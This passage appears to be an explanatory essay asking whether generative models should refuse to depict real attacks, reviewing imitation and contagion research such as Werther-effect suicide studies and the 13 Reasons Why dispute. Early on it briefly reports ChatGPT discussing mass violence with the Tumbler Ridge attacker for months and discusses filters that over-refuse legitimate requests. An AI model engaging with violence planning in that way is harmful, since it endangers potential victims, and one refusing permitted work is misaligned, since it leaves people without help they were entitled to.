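# Should generative models refuse to depict real attacks? The evidence on imitation

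## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images, audio, video or game content from a request in ordinary language. Some people use them to depict real attacks, which here means depicting an identifiable mass killing or terrorist attack, its perpetrator or its victims. Developers have to decide which of these requests a model should refuse. One common argument for refusing is that a depiction could lead someone to imitate the attack.

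The worry that people will imitate the crimes they see depicted is much older than AI. In *Copycat Crime and Copycat Criminals* (2022), the criminologist Ray Surette cites a 1728 pamphlet that blamed a play, *The Beggar's Opera*, for turning an honest young man into a highway robber. In the 1930s Hollywood adopted a production code that required films to show murder in a way that would not inspire imitation. Most of the relevant research also concerns older media, such as news reports of suicide, coverage of mass killings, television drama and crime films. Before applying that research to generative models, we need to know exactly what the argument for refusal claims.

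### What people ask for, and how a model refuses

A generative model might receive five requests about the same attack. A newspaper's graphics editor wants a floor plan that shows where the attacker went and when the police arrived. A history teacher wants a reconstruction of the street as it looked that morning. A screenwriter wants a scene in which two survivors hide in a storeroom. A fourth user wants a video of the killings from the attacker's point of view, and a fifth wants a clip, set to music, that shows the attacker as a hero.

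The hero clip is a glorifying depiction, meaning it presents the attacker or the attack as admirable, attractive or funny. A flattering portrait counts even if it shows no violence. The video from the attacker's viewpoint is harder to classify. A court might want such a video to establish what the attacker could see, and a member of an online group that admires mass killers might want a nearly identical one.

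Developers train a model to decline some requests and put separate filters around it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes the filters for an image generator. A language model first checks the request against the company's policy. A monitoring model then examines the text and any pictures the user supplied, and examines the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI also suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse, which the card describes as a measure for biological risks. When OpenAI tested prompts designed to produce extremist images, the system blocked 15.4% of them and produced a harmless picture for the rest.

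Filters also block requests that the developer's own rules would allow, which is called over-refusal. The newspaper's floor plan seems likely to be refused this way because it combines a real building, real deaths and the route of an attack.

Helping someone plan an attack is a separate issue from depicting one. Dupré, in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (2026), reported on an investigation which found that the attacker at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in 2026 had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months. Talk 650 KSTE's *AI Report* (2026) covers a lawsuit in which Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of aiding violent acts. These disputes are about advice and how a chatbot should respond when a user talks about violence. A model can give tactical advice or depict a real attack without doing the other, as when it paints a memorial scene. The two issues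 overlap when a depiction is exact enough to teach technique, but a rule against giving instructions would cover that case regardless of one's view on imitation.

### The chain of causes

For a refusal to prevent an attack by preventing imitation, all of the following would have to be true of the depiction if the model produced it:

1. Somebody makes the depiction.
2. It spreads.
3. A susceptible person sees it.
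4. It changes what that person does.
5. Other available material would not have had the same effect.

Most public argument is about whether depictions change behaviour. Whether other material could take their place gets less attention, but it may matter more. Real attacks leave behind news footage, court records, documentaries and sometimes the attacker's own writing or video. A refusal saves nobody if a man who cannot get a generated clip watches the original footage instead and then does what he would have done anyway.

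Surette's definition of copycat crime includes a test of this type: without the media, the later crime would not have occurred or would have taken a different form. The test is harder for refusal to pass, because refusal removes only one generated depiction and leaves everything else in place. It is easier to pass where nothing similar exists, for instance a viewpoint video of an attack that nobody filmed.

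The person who asks for the depiction may also be the person susceptible to imitating the attack, in which case the depiction could lead to imitation without spreading to anyone else. The question is then whether making and watching it changes that person, or whether the request only reveals an interest they already had.

Doubt about any one step makes the conclusion doubtful too. Even so, a small chance of contributing to a massacre could justify refusing a request of little value, though it would be a much weaker reason for refusing the teacher's request.

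### Two attacks a week apart

Suppose a man attacks a market on 3 May, and another man attacks a railway station in a different city on 10 May. Newspapers call the station attack a copycat. What might really have happened?

The two attacks may be unconnected. If six attacks a year fell on dates chosen at random, there would be about a 45% chance in any given year that at least two came within seven days of each other. A single close pair is therefore poor evidence of clustering, which means that events fall closer together in time than chance predicts. Showing clustering takes a long record, and even then it doesn't establish the cause. Both men might have chosen a date near the same election. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) uses the term environmental confounding for shared surroundings that affect connected people alike and so look like influence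 between them.

Imitation means that a particular earlier act or depiction shaped what a person did. If imitation explains the station attack, the attacker watched footage from the market and copied what he saw.

Contagion is a rise in the rate of an act across a population because earlier instances became known. Here the news from the market moved a number of people slightly closer to violence, and the country had more attacks that month than it otherwise would have. The station attack may have been one of the extra ones, though nobody could say which attacks were extra. Contagion and imitation often occur together, but each can occur without the other. A man who was going to attack regardless can copy the market attack in detail without adding to the rate. Contagion without imitation is also possible. Cheng, Li and colleagues, in *Suicide Contagion* (2014), describe a theory from the psychologist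 Wheeler in which a person already inclined to an act, but held back by inner restraint, goes ahead after seeing someone else do it unpunished. The person takes the earlier act as permission, and the later act need not look much like it.

Selection can also look like influence, because people already drawn to violence seek out violent material. The police find forty clips of the market attack on the station attacker's laptop, but he had collected them because he was already planning his attack, and he would have carried it out without them.

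Researchers have not always kept these ideas apart. Cheng and colleagues reviewed 340 publications and found that a fifth used "contagion" simply to mean clustering, while another 11% gave no clear definition. If contagion means clustering, then citing clustering as proof of contagion is circular. Meindl and Ivy (2017), in *Mass shootings*, object that the word describes spread over time without explaining how a behaviour spreads, and propose imitation as the mechanism. According to *Suicide and Youth*, several researchers prefer "imitation" because the comparison with infection leaves out the person's own decision.

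Selection is the hardest of these to rule out. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed why for people who know each other. Suppose the two attackers were friends online. The market attack is evidence of its attacker's hidden traits, perhaps a consuming grievance. His friend probably shares those traits, since people befriend others like themselves, and the traits help to predict the station attack. So one attack statistically predicts the other even if it had no influence. Adding each man's past behaviour to the analysis does not solve the problem. Researchers have to measure the hidden traits that matter or make strong assumptions about them.

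The proof concerns ties between people, but much the same reasoning applies to a viewer and a clip, because a viewer's traits help determine what he watches. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *When severe violence becomes a script*, argues this for killings by mothers with psychosis, and concludes that resemblance between a crime and something in the media is weak evidence of influence. His main example is a 2002 murder trial in Texas, in which the prosecution's expert testified about a television drama episode that did not exist. According to the expert, the episode showed a woman drowning her children and escaping conviction, and it aired shortly before the defendant drowned hers. The prosecution used this testimony to suggest that she had copied the programme. An appeals court reversed the conviction in 2005, and a second jury found her not guilty by reason of insanity.

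Observation alone rarely settles the matter, but the distinction is important because it determines whether refusal can work. Shalizi and Thomas use the old question about whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did. Restraining your friend protects you if their example would make you jump, but not if you are friends because you both like jumping off bridges. Withholding a depiction is a similar attempt at restraint.

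### How to read a rate ratio

Much of the evidence is reported as rate ratios. A rate ratio is the rate after exposure divided by the expected rate. If a country expects 100 suicides in a month and records 113 after heavy news coverage of a celebrity's suicide, the ratio is 1.13, or 13% more. The counts in this example are invented, but the ratio comes from *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, a pooled analysis by Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues. A ratio of 1 means no change, and 0.9 means 10% fewer.

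Counts also vary by luck, and a confidence interval shows how much room that leaves. With 113 deaths against 100 expected, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.93 to 1.36, so the data fit a small fall about as comfortably as they fit a rise of a quarter or more. With 11,300 against 10,000 the ratio is the same, but the interval shrinks to about 1.11 to 1.15. (Both calculations assume that researchers know the expected number exactly and that only chance moves the count. Real studies are messier.)

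The "95%" describes the method used to calculate the interval. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if researchers calculated such intervals repeatedly in valid studies, 95% of them on average would contain the true value. This does not mean that any particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found the belief that it does widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

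These problems are worse when events are rare. Suppose researchers expect two mass killings in some period and count three. The ratio is 1.5, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.4, so the result is consistent with attacks having fallen by two thirds or more than quadrupled. A study with that result would report no statistically significant effect, and Greenland and colleagues warn against treating such a finding as proof that the effect is absent or even small.

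A ratio also doesn't show the size of an increase in absolute numbers. A thirteen per cent rise in suicides in a large country means a great many more deaths, but the same rise from six attacks a year means less than one additional attack a year.

### Three things a depiction might do

A depiction might cause an attack that would not otherwise have happened. It might also change the timing of an attack that was coming anyway, or its form, such as the target, the weapon, the attacker's clothes or the message left behind.

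Researchers who stop counting too early can mistake incidents that an attack only brought forward for additional incidents that it caused. Suppose a country expects 10 violent incidents a week and records 13, 11, 8 and 8 in the four weeks after a notorious attack. After two weeks the rate ratio is 1.2 (24 incidents against an expected 20). After four weeks the total is 40, exactly as expected, and the attack has only brought some incidents forward. An attack may also change the form violence takes without changing the number of incidents.

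Surette thinks that media more often work as a "rudder" for crime than as a "trigger", steering people whose motives came from somewhere else. Mohiyeddini takes a similar view of the killings he studies, though he says his model is untested. If they are also right about mass attacks, the case for refusal is weakened but not eliminated. A borrowed method may kill more people than one the attacker would have thought of himself, or it may point him at different victims. A delay also gives family or police more time to notice something. Preventing an attack altogether is the benefit people usually have in mind, but it is the hardest of the three to observe, because an attack that would not have happened without the media looks like any other, whereas copied clothing is visible in a photograph.

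### Which studies bear on which step

Studies that compare rates before and after coverage test whether exposure changes behaviour in a population, but they usually don't show who saw what. Clustering studies provide even less direct evidence of imitation. In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (2015), Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues fitted attacks in the United States to a self-exciting model, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. A good fit suggests that attacks come in bursts, but it cannot by itself show that depictions caused them.

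Some study designs deal with selection directly. In an experiment, researchers decide at random who watches what, although they measure moods and thoughts instead of attacks. Without an experiment, they can look for an instrumental variable, an outside factor that changes exposure but should affect the outcome only through that exposure. An earthquake abroad that pushes an attack out of the news might work, since potential attackers have no control over it.

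Case studies use diaries, search histories and statements to determine whether an attacker copied a particular predecessor. They provide strong evidence about the form of attacks, but they cannot show whether the overall rate of attacks rose. Mohiyeddini therefore sees no direct contradiction between studies that find imitation in individual cases and studies that find no rise across the population.

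Studies of what happens when newspapers or platforms withhold some material while the rest stays available address whether other material would have had the same effect. Records of how people use generative models are evidence about the earlier steps, namely who makes these depictions and how far they spread. The central step is whether exposure changes what people do. The most developed evidence on this comes from research on suicide, partly because there are enough deaths to count.

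## Suicide rates before and after news coverage

In 1774 Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a novel whose hero kills himself over a love he cannot have. Readers across Europe reportedly did the same, and the authorities in Leipzig and Copenhagen banned the book. Nobody established at the time whether suicides had risen. A century later the sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that imitation might affect a few people close to a suicide but could not change a national suicide rate, and that those people would soon have killed themselves anyway. Phillips (1974), in *The influence of suggestion on suicide*, tested Durkheim's view against American death records. He named the result the Werther effect, after the novel, and the term now means a rise in suicides after media portrayals of suicide.

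Phillips listed the suicides that the *New York Times* had reported on its front page between 1947 and 1967. For each one, he compared the number of suicides in the United States that month with the average for the same month in the years before and after. For instance, a Ku Klux Klan leader killed himself at the start of November 1965, when newspapers revealed his Jewish origins. The country recorded 1,710 suicides that month, 58 more than the average of 1,652 for November 1964 (1,639) and November 1966 (1,665). If a story appeared after the 23rd, Phillips used the following month instead, because he assumed that imitation lasts about two weeks.

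He could make 33 such comparisons. Suicides exceeded the expected number in 26 of them and fell short in seven. If rises and falls were equally likely, chance would produce 26 or more rises less than once in a thousand tries. The excess averaged about 58 deaths per story over two months.

Phillips then considered other explanations. If bad times had caused both the famous suicide and the others, the rise should have begun before the story, but he found no excess in the preceding month. Coroners who had just read about a suicide might have been quicker to rule a doubtful death a suicide. Fewer deaths should then have been recorded as accidents and homicides, but he reported no sign of that. Grief was another possibility, so he checked the months after the deaths of eight American presidents. Suicides rose after five and fell after three, a split that chance could easily produce.

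Phillips also checked whether suicides later dipped, as they would if the stories only hastened deaths that were coming anyway, as Durkheim thought. He found no dip in the next few months. He accepted that the stories could still have hastened some deaths that would otherwise have happened years later.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

The excess is only as accurate as the expected number of suicides, which nobody can observe. Phillips's averaging corrects for the season, because it compares November with November, and for a linear trend, but not for a trend whose slope changes. If a country had 1,600 suicides in one November and 1,700 in each of the next two, the method would give an expected count of 1,650 for the middle year and an excess of 50 deaths, even if no newspaper had mentioned suicide.

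Later researchers reanalysed his data with better methods and got varying results. *Suicide and the news and information media* (Pirkis, Blood and colleagues, 2018), a review of 163 studies, summarises them. Wasserman adjusted for unemployment, war and population and found no overall effect of front-page suicide stories, but he did find a rise in suicides after those about celebrities. Stack then discovered that Wasserman had missed about three quarters of the celebrity stories. With a corrected list, Stack found increases after the suicides of entertainers and politicians, and a smaller increase after the suicides of people who were not famous. Hittner used a different statistical correction and found no association.

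Most recent work uses an interrupted time series. Researchers fit a model to the trend and seasonal pattern in a long run of counts from before an event, project it forward, and compare the projection with what happened. *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams* (Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes, 2018) applies this method to the American actor's death by suicide in August 2014. The model, built on monthly counts from 1999 onwards, projected 16,849 suicides in the United States from August to December, but the country recorded 18,690. The paper describes the 1,841 extra deaths as a 9.85% increase, but it calculates that percentage from the observed deaths. Measured against the expected number, as a rate ratio requires, the increase is 10.9%.

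A time-series analysis still assumes that the old pattern would have continued without the actor's death. The number of American suicides was already rising, by roughly half between 2003 and 2020, so if the model slightly underestimated that rise, the estimated effect of the death would be too large. The estimate would also include the effect of anything else that influenced suicides in August 2014. Researchers can reduce this problem by studying many such deaths on different dates, since another cause is unlikely to coincide with every one.

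The measured effect also depends on the time window. Suppose suicides run 15% above normal for two weeks and then return to normal. The ratio of observed to normal suicides is 1.15 over those two weeks, but about 1.04 over eight weeks. Researchers who try several windows and publish the most striking result will exaggerate the effect, even if their data are accurate.

Monthly counts have a further flaw, because someone who died on the 2nd counts as having died "after" a story printed on the 10th. Phillips partly answered this by showing that when a story ran in the first half of a month, 98% of the two-month excess fell in that same month, compared with 47% for later stories. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if publication set off the rise. Daily counts are better, provided the dates are right. Kessler (1984) showed that a separate Phillips study, of television serials, was invalid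 because Phillips had misdated eight of its 13 events. Jonas analysed German daily counts for 1968 to 1980 both ways. Pirkis and colleagues report that suicides rose under either method, but that Phillips's approach gave the larger increase. Some of the effect in the older literature therefore probably comes from the method.

A few researchers have checked records of individual deaths to find out whether the people who died had seen the coverage. After a popular television reporter in Quebec killed himself in January 1999, researchers read 79 coroners' records from the following weeks and found direct evidence of his influence in ten. In Hong Kong, 13 suicide notes or police files from 2003 mentioned a singer who had died that April. Such evidence shows that the person was thinking about the famous death, but it doesn't show that they would otherwise have lived.

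### The pooled estimate

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues published the most careful review of this research in the *BMJ* in 2020. They included studies that counted deaths before and after news of real suicides and followed the population for no more than two months. They found 31 qualifying studies among 8,823 references. The team based its main analyses on the 20 studies it judged to be at moderate risk of bias. It judged the other 11, including Phillips's, to be at serious risk and used them only as a check.

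Fourteen studies measured total suicides after the suicide of a celebrity. Their pooled rate ratio was 1.13, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.08 to 1.18, over a typical follow-up of 28 days. When the media had reported the celebrity's method, the ratio for suicides by that method was 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44), based on eleven studies. Five studies of general reporting on suicide, whether or not it involved a celebrity, found no detectable association.

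*Suicide and the media* (University of Bristol, 2020) converts the 13% rise in suicides after coverage of a celebrity's suicide into a number of deaths. The United Kingdom had 6,507 suicides in 2018, or about 542 a month, so a 13% rise means about 70 more deaths in a month, with a confidence interval of roughly 43 to 98. That is a large toll from a single news event, but it is about one person in a million in a country of some 66 million.

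Together, the two ratios suggest that coverage of celebrity suicides does more than change which method people use. If it changed only the method, suicides by the reported method would rise but the total would stay the same, whereas both rose. The analysis can't show whether the additional deaths were new or would have happened later anyway, because none of its studies followed people beyond two months.

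The 13% is an average of widely differing results, so it is not a single Werther effect that can be applied to the next case. The team estimated that chance could not explain 83.5% of the variation among the celebrity studies, which is high. Some of that variation came from who had died. The ratio was 1.17 in studies of entertainers and 1.08 in studies of other or mixed celebrities.

There were also signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often. Results from small studies vary a lot by chance, and if journals published all of them, they should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. Few of the celebrity studies had results between "no effect" and the average. If others in that range went unpublished, the estimate of 1.13 is too high. Adding the studies at serious risk of bias lowered the estimate to 1.10, and so did keeping only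 one of the three studies about Robin Williams.

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues rated no study at low risk of bias, and they say they could not test causation. None of the studies was a randomised experiment, because researchers cannot randomly assign which countries hear of a film star's death. The case for a causal effect rests on the timing of the rises, their repetition across countries and decades, the shift towards the reported method, and the case files. Together these are fairly strong evidence, even given the I² values and funnel plots, but they support the claim that suicides rise after some celebrity suicides much better than they support any exact percentage.

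### Counting positive results

By contrast, an earlier review, *Suicide in the media* (2005), seems to show that most of the evidence is against a copycat effect. Stack, who also co-wrote the *BMJ* analysis, examined 419 findings from 55 studies, and only 36% of the findings showed such an effect.

Counting how many studies found a significant rise treats a study too small to detect an effect as evidence against one. Suppose ten studies each cover a period in which 100 suicides would be expected, and the true ratio of actual to expected suicides is 1.13. Each study needs around 121 deaths to reach statistical significance, and with a true average of 113, only about a quarter of studies will record that many. Most of the ten would therefore count as finding no effect. Adding up the deaths instead gives about 1,130 against an expected 1,000, with a confidence interval for the ratio of roughly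 1.06 to 1.20, and a reviewer would conclude that suicides rose.

If coverage had no effect, chance would produce significant rises in only two or three findings out of a hundred. The 36% in Stack's count is far higher, though selective publication could account for it. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues object that Stack did not weigh the quality of the studies, allow for overlapping data or extract effect sizes. But pooling results into one average can hide that the effect is present in some circumstances and absent in others.

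Stack found that the odds of reporting a copycat effect were about five times higher in studies that looked at the suicide of an entertainer or politician. Studies of stories that stressed negative views of suicide were 99% less likely to report one. Both findings matter for attacks, because news coverage nearly always presents a massacre as terrible.

### Recent and mixed results

The response to the same celebrity's suicide can vary considerably between countries. Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2024) note in *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* that suicides rose in the United States, Canada and Australia after Robin Williams's death, but researchers found no significant increase in England and Wales. In South Korea, according to *The Werther Effect of Two Celebrity Suicides*, only three of 11 entertainers' suicides had a significant effect on suicide risk. Yet in *The Werther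 effect of celebrity suicides*, Ha and Yang (2021) pooled heavily publicised South Korean cases from 2005 to 2018 and found 16.4% more suicides within a day of the reports. A few very strong responses may account for much of an average like that.

Shaman and colleagues tried to measure how suicide spreads, using a model like those used for infectious disease. In the model, people move from not considering suicide to considering it, and some go on to die. Contact with others who are considering suicide, or memory of someone who has died, can speed up these moves. The team fitted the model to death records and calls to the national crisis line around the deaths of Robin Williams and of Kate Spade and Anthony Bourdain, who died three days apart in 2018. They estimated that after Williams died, the rate at which his death and others pushed people already considering suicide towards acting roughly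 tripled, then returned to its earlier level within two weeks. The number of people considering suicide stayed high for longer.

The model assumes from the start that contagion accounts for 10% of suicides in normal times, so it does not test whether contagion exists. Crisis-line calls are also an imperfect measure of suicidal thoughts, since a publicity campaign, for example, can increase calls. The work does add an estimate of how briefly the effect lasts, if contagion works roughly as the model supposes.

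Emura, Kanata and colleagues (2025), in *Sex and age differences in the association between routine suicide newspaper reporting*, examined ordinary news instead of celebrity deaths. They collected 1,205 articles on 676 incidents from four Japanese newspapers and compared admissions after suicide attempts at one Tokyo hospital in the week before and after each report. Changes in admissions were not significantly associated with the age or sex of the person who died, or with whether the incident involved a famous person, several deaths or a murder-suicide. Reports of certain methods were associated with more admissions in some groups and fewer in others.

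The null result for killings followed by suicide would be relevant to the question of attacks, since such incidents made up over a quarter of the sample. But the hospital admitted only about three such patients a week, so the study could easily have missed a rise of 13%. The scattered results for particular methods are also hard to interpret because the researchers compared so many combinations of method, age and sex.

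### How coverage might work, and when it might protect

Two of the three mechanisms researchers usually propose are identification and normalisation. In identification, a person sees themselves in the one who died. This fits the larger ratio for entertainers and Ha and Yang's finding that people responded more strongly to celebrities of their own gender. In normalisation, coverage makes suicide look like an accepted way to deal with trouble, which resembles Wheeler's idea that one person's act can serve as permission for another's. Normalisation is the hardest of the three to test with death counts because it produces no distinctive pattern in them.

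The remaining mechanism is information, since coverage can bring a method to mind or lead a reader to sources that explain it. The 30% rise in deaths by the reported method fits this. *Internet Search Activity for Intentional Self-Harm Forums After a High-Profile News Publication* (Kelsall, Gimbrone and colleagues, 2024) reports a finding that also fits: American searches for websites that encourage suicide peaked in the week of a prominent news story about them and stayed high for six months. Searching for these websites is very different from attempting suicide, though, and some of the searchers were presumably just curious.

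If a story's content determines its effect, some stories might prevent suicides. The Papageno effect is a fall in suicides or suicidal thoughts after portrayals of people coping with a crisis. It is named after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who plans to kill himself until three boys remind him of another way out. *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement*, a 2024 Canadian paper, cites earlier work in Toronto in which suicides rose in the weeks after harmful stories and fell in the weeks after stories of survival.

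Research on the Papageno effect includes randomised trials, which research on celebrity deaths lacks, because researchers can ethically assign people to read about someone who recovered. According to *A machine learning approach to detect potentially harmful and protective suicide-related content*, stories of hope and recovery have the strongest evidence of benefit, including a meta-analysis of such trials. Whether better thoughts and feelings lead to fewer deaths still has to be judged from observational studies such as Toronto's.

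A subject alone does not make a depiction harmful. A story about suicide can raise or lower the risk of suicide, so a rule against all such stories would also block the protective ones.

### From suicide to attacks

One can reasonably argue that these findings also apply to attacks. They show that news can change the number of people who do something deliberate, grave and irreversible, which many people would doubt on intuition alone. The proposed mechanisms are also not specific to suicide. A man with a grievance might identify with an attacker, take the attack as permission, or learn a technique from it.

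Phillips made an early attempt to extend the idea to killing others. In *Airplane Accidents, Murder, and the Mass Media* (1980), he reported that fatal air crashes in the United States increased for about nine days after heavily publicised murder-suicides. He suspected that some of the crashes were disguised murder-suicides. But he only counted crashes, and without evidence that pilots caused the additional ones on purpose, the study gives little support to the idea that publicity causes killings.

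Mohiyeddini calls suicide the best-established imitation effect, but treats it only as an analogy when discussing a different kind of violence. Three differences from suicide seem especially important for mass attacks.

Suicides are far more common than massacres. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite a survey in which 9.4 million American adults, or 4%, had seriously considered suicide in the past year, and 2.7 million of them had made plans. News of a celebrity's suicide therefore reaches many people who are already close to acting. The number of people close to committing a massacre is unknown but must be far smaller. With so few attacks, a rise of 13% would be nearly impossible to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers need a period of exposure in which about 480 events would normally be expected. Britain has that many suicides in a month. A country with six attacks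 a year would need 80 years, even if every day counted as exposure. A study that finds no rise of this size in attacks is therefore very weak evidence that there was none.

Suicide and mass attacks also differ in what they require. A person can act on a suicidal impulse within a day, so an influence that fades in two weeks can still lead to many deaths. A mass attacker usually needs a weapon, a place and some preparation, and has to be willing to kill strangers. A two-week influence could prompt someone who has already prepared, but it is less likely to turn someone with an idle interest into an attacker. Immersion in material about earlier attacks might instead influence attackers over months or years, but the suicide studies followed up for two months or less, so they provide no evidence about that.

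The last difference is the person being imitated. The clearest results concern celebrities the public knew and often loved. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect*, a literature review, concludes that suicides by entertainers and political figures prompt imitation, while those by famous villains and the economic elite do not. However, *Age and sex subgroups vulnerable to copycat suicide* describes a South Korean businessman, heir to the founder of a leading company, whose suicide had at least as large an effect as other celebrities' suicides, perhaps because it received so much coverage.

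The importance of admiration makes grief a more plausible cause than Phillips thought. He rejected it partly because most of the people in his front-page stories had been little known before they died, and many had been in trouble with the law. Later work found the effect mainly after celebrity suicides, which weakens that argument, although his check on presidents' deaths still counts against grief. If mourning for a beloved entertainer explains part of the 13%, that part would not occur after attacks, because hardly anyone mourns the attacker.

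Some online groups, known as attacker fandom, do admire mass killers. To their members, an attacker may have something like the standing that a film star has with the public. The finding about villains is less reassuring for this audience because it describes how the general population responds. The suicide research therefore most strongly supports concern about glorifying depictions that reach people already inclined to admire the attacker. It gives much less support to refusing to draw a floor plan for a graphics editor or write a scene about two survivors hiding in a storeroom.

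The Papageno findings do not apply neatly to attacks either. A story about surviving a suicidal crisis helps because a reader at risk can identify with the person who got through it. The equivalent for attacks would be a story about someone who planned violence and turned back, not a portrait of the victims. None of the suicide studies tested either kind of story on people who were considering an attack.

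## Fictional depictions: drama, films and experiments

Generated depictions of real attacks are closer to drama than to news in how much their makers can choose. An editor who reports a suicide can choose the headline and the length of the story, but not who died or why. A screenwriter can choose all of it, including whether the character has friends who might help, whether the camera shows the death, and how everyone feels afterwards. Someone who asks a model to depict a real attack has much of the same freedom, because although the attack happened, the viewpoint, faces, dialogue and music are invented or staged.

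Studies of fiction also avoid the problem of grief, which may explain some of the rise in suicides after a celebrity's death. No real person dies when a character does, so any effect must come from the depiction or the talk surrounding it. Broadcasters set the date in advance, so researchers can start collecting data before the programme airs.

### Two television dramas

In 1981 West German television showed a six-part serial about a 19-year-old student who kills himself on a railway, and repeated it in 1982. Schmidtke and Häfner (1988), in *The Werther effect after television films*, used the repeat as a natural experiment. A rise in suicides after one broadcast could be a coincidence, but for an unrelated cause to explain a rise after both, it would have to have occurred both times.

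Railway suicides rose most among males aged 15 to 19, by up to 175% over periods of up to ten weeks. The rise was smaller in older groups, with none among men over 40 or women over 30. Schmidtke and Häfner also found that, among males under 30, the increases after the two broadcasts corresponded closely with the size of their audiences.

It is hard to think of another cause that would produce this pattern. However, the figures cover only railway suicides, and some of the extra deaths may have been suicides that would otherwise have happened by another method. "Up to 175%" is the largest increase in the most affected group, so it is a poor measure of the effect on suicides overall.

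Hawton, Simkin and colleagues (1999) knew in advance that *Casualty*, a popular BBC hospital drama, would feature a pilot's overdose on 2 November 1996. For *Effects of a drug overdose in a television drama*, they counted overdose patients at 49 hospitals for three weeks before and three weeks after the episode, 4,403 in all. Arrivals rose by 17% in the first week (95% confidence interval 7% to 28%) and by 9% in the second (0% to 19%), then returned to their earlier level in the third. Deaths in England and Wales from the drug in the episode did not rise, with 34 in the three weeks before the broadcast and 26 in a similar period afterwards.

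The team also collected questionnaires on 1,047 patients. Among those who watched *Casualty*, use of the drug shown in the episode doubled after the broadcast, but it hardly changed among the others. Thirty-two patients who came in during the first week had seen the episode, and a fifth said it had influenced their decision to take an overdose. A few patients said they had avoided the drug because the episode made its dangers clear.

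This is good evidence that the episode changed which drug people took. The evidence that it caused additional overdoses is weaker than the 17% suggests. Before the broadcast, about 16% of overdose patients had watched the previous week's programme, and in the week after it 18% had seen the episode. Suppose a hospital normally had 100 such patients a week, 16 of them viewers. After the broadcast it had 117, and 18% of 117 is 21. Viewers would then account for only about five of the 17 extra patients. The others may have heard about the episode from someone else, or something unrelated may have raised overdoses that week. (Hospitals returned questionnaires for only about half of their patients, so this split is rough.)

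### The pooled estimate

Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, treated fiction much as the 2020 *BMJ* review had treated news. They found 12 usable studies, six of suicides and six of suicide attempts. They judged only two in each group to be at moderate risk of bias and the rest, including the German study, at serious risk.

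| Outcome | Studies pooled | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides | 2 at moderate risk of bias | 1.18 (1.09 to 1.27) |
| Suicides | all 6 | 1.18 (1.00 to 1.40) |
| Attempts | 2 at moderate risk of bias | 1.33 (0.84 to 2.09) |
| Attempts | all 6 | 1.25 (1.07 to 1.47) |

The ratio of 1.18 in the first row comes from two studies of the same television series, *13 Reasons Why*. It estimates how young people in the United States and Canada responded to that programme and can't be generalised to fiction as a whole, even though it looks firmer than the 1.13 for celebrity suicides. Members of the review team had led both studies, so they could reanalyse the data to allow for the month of advertising before the release, which they could not do for other people's work.

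The two better studies of attempts were the *Casualty* study and one at a children's hospital in Oklahoma, again about *13 Reasons Why*. Their results differed so much that the pooled interval runs from a 16% fall in attempts to a doubling. The team also found likely publication bias among the studies of suicides and possible bias among the six studies of attempts, all of which reported a ratio above 1.

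Many of the older studies could not separate a programme's effect from that of the time of year. In *The impact of suicide in television movies* (1986), Gould and Shaffer counted teenagers' suicide attempts in the New York area around four television films. They found an average of 22 attempts in the two weeks after a broadcast, against 14 in the two weeks before. But attempts vary with the season, and two of the films aired so close together that the weeks after the first overlapped with the weeks before the second.

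Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues think the older results are mixed partly because the stories differed so much. Only two of the 15 soap opera plots in one American study ended in a death, and a British series from 1972 was about the volunteers of a suicide helpline, while *13 Reasons Why* tells one story about a single death. Their explanation is plausible and fits the research on news, where the effect also depends on the story. But they proposed it after seeing the results, and nobody can test it yet because only one series in the better studies of deaths looks harmful.

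### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

Netflix released all 13 episodes of the first season of *13 Reasons Why* on 31 March 2017. The series is about a 17-year-old girl who kills herself and leaves tapes for the people she blames. It showed her death in detail, in a scene Netflix later removed, and presented asking for help as useless.

Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, analysed monthly suicide rates in the United States from 2013 to 2017. Among people aged 10 to 17, the rate in April 2017 was 1.29 times what the earlier trend and the season predicted (1.09 to 1.53). A second method, which forecast the rest of the year, estimated 195 extra suicides by the end of December. Neither adult suicides nor homicides rose significantly. The team checked homicides because worsening conditions for young people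 might have raised both homicides and suicides.

Two findings fit poorly with the idea that the series caused the rise. The team had expected the series to affect girls most, but the rise was statistically significant only among boys. Suicides were also above the forecast in March, when the series was available only on the last day.

The difference between boys and girls is less of a problem than it seems. The ratio was 1.35 for boys (1.12 to 1.64) and 1.15 for girls (0.89 to 1.50). These intervals overlap heavily, so the data do not show that boys responded more strongly.

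The figure of 195 deaths is harder to defend. Only 58 occurred in April, and the other 137 were spread over the rest of the year, long after most people had stopped discussing the series. The published interval of 168 to 222 is also too narrow. About 1,350 people in this age group died by suicide in those nine months, and chance alone can easily move a count that size by 70 in either direction, even before allowing for forecast error.

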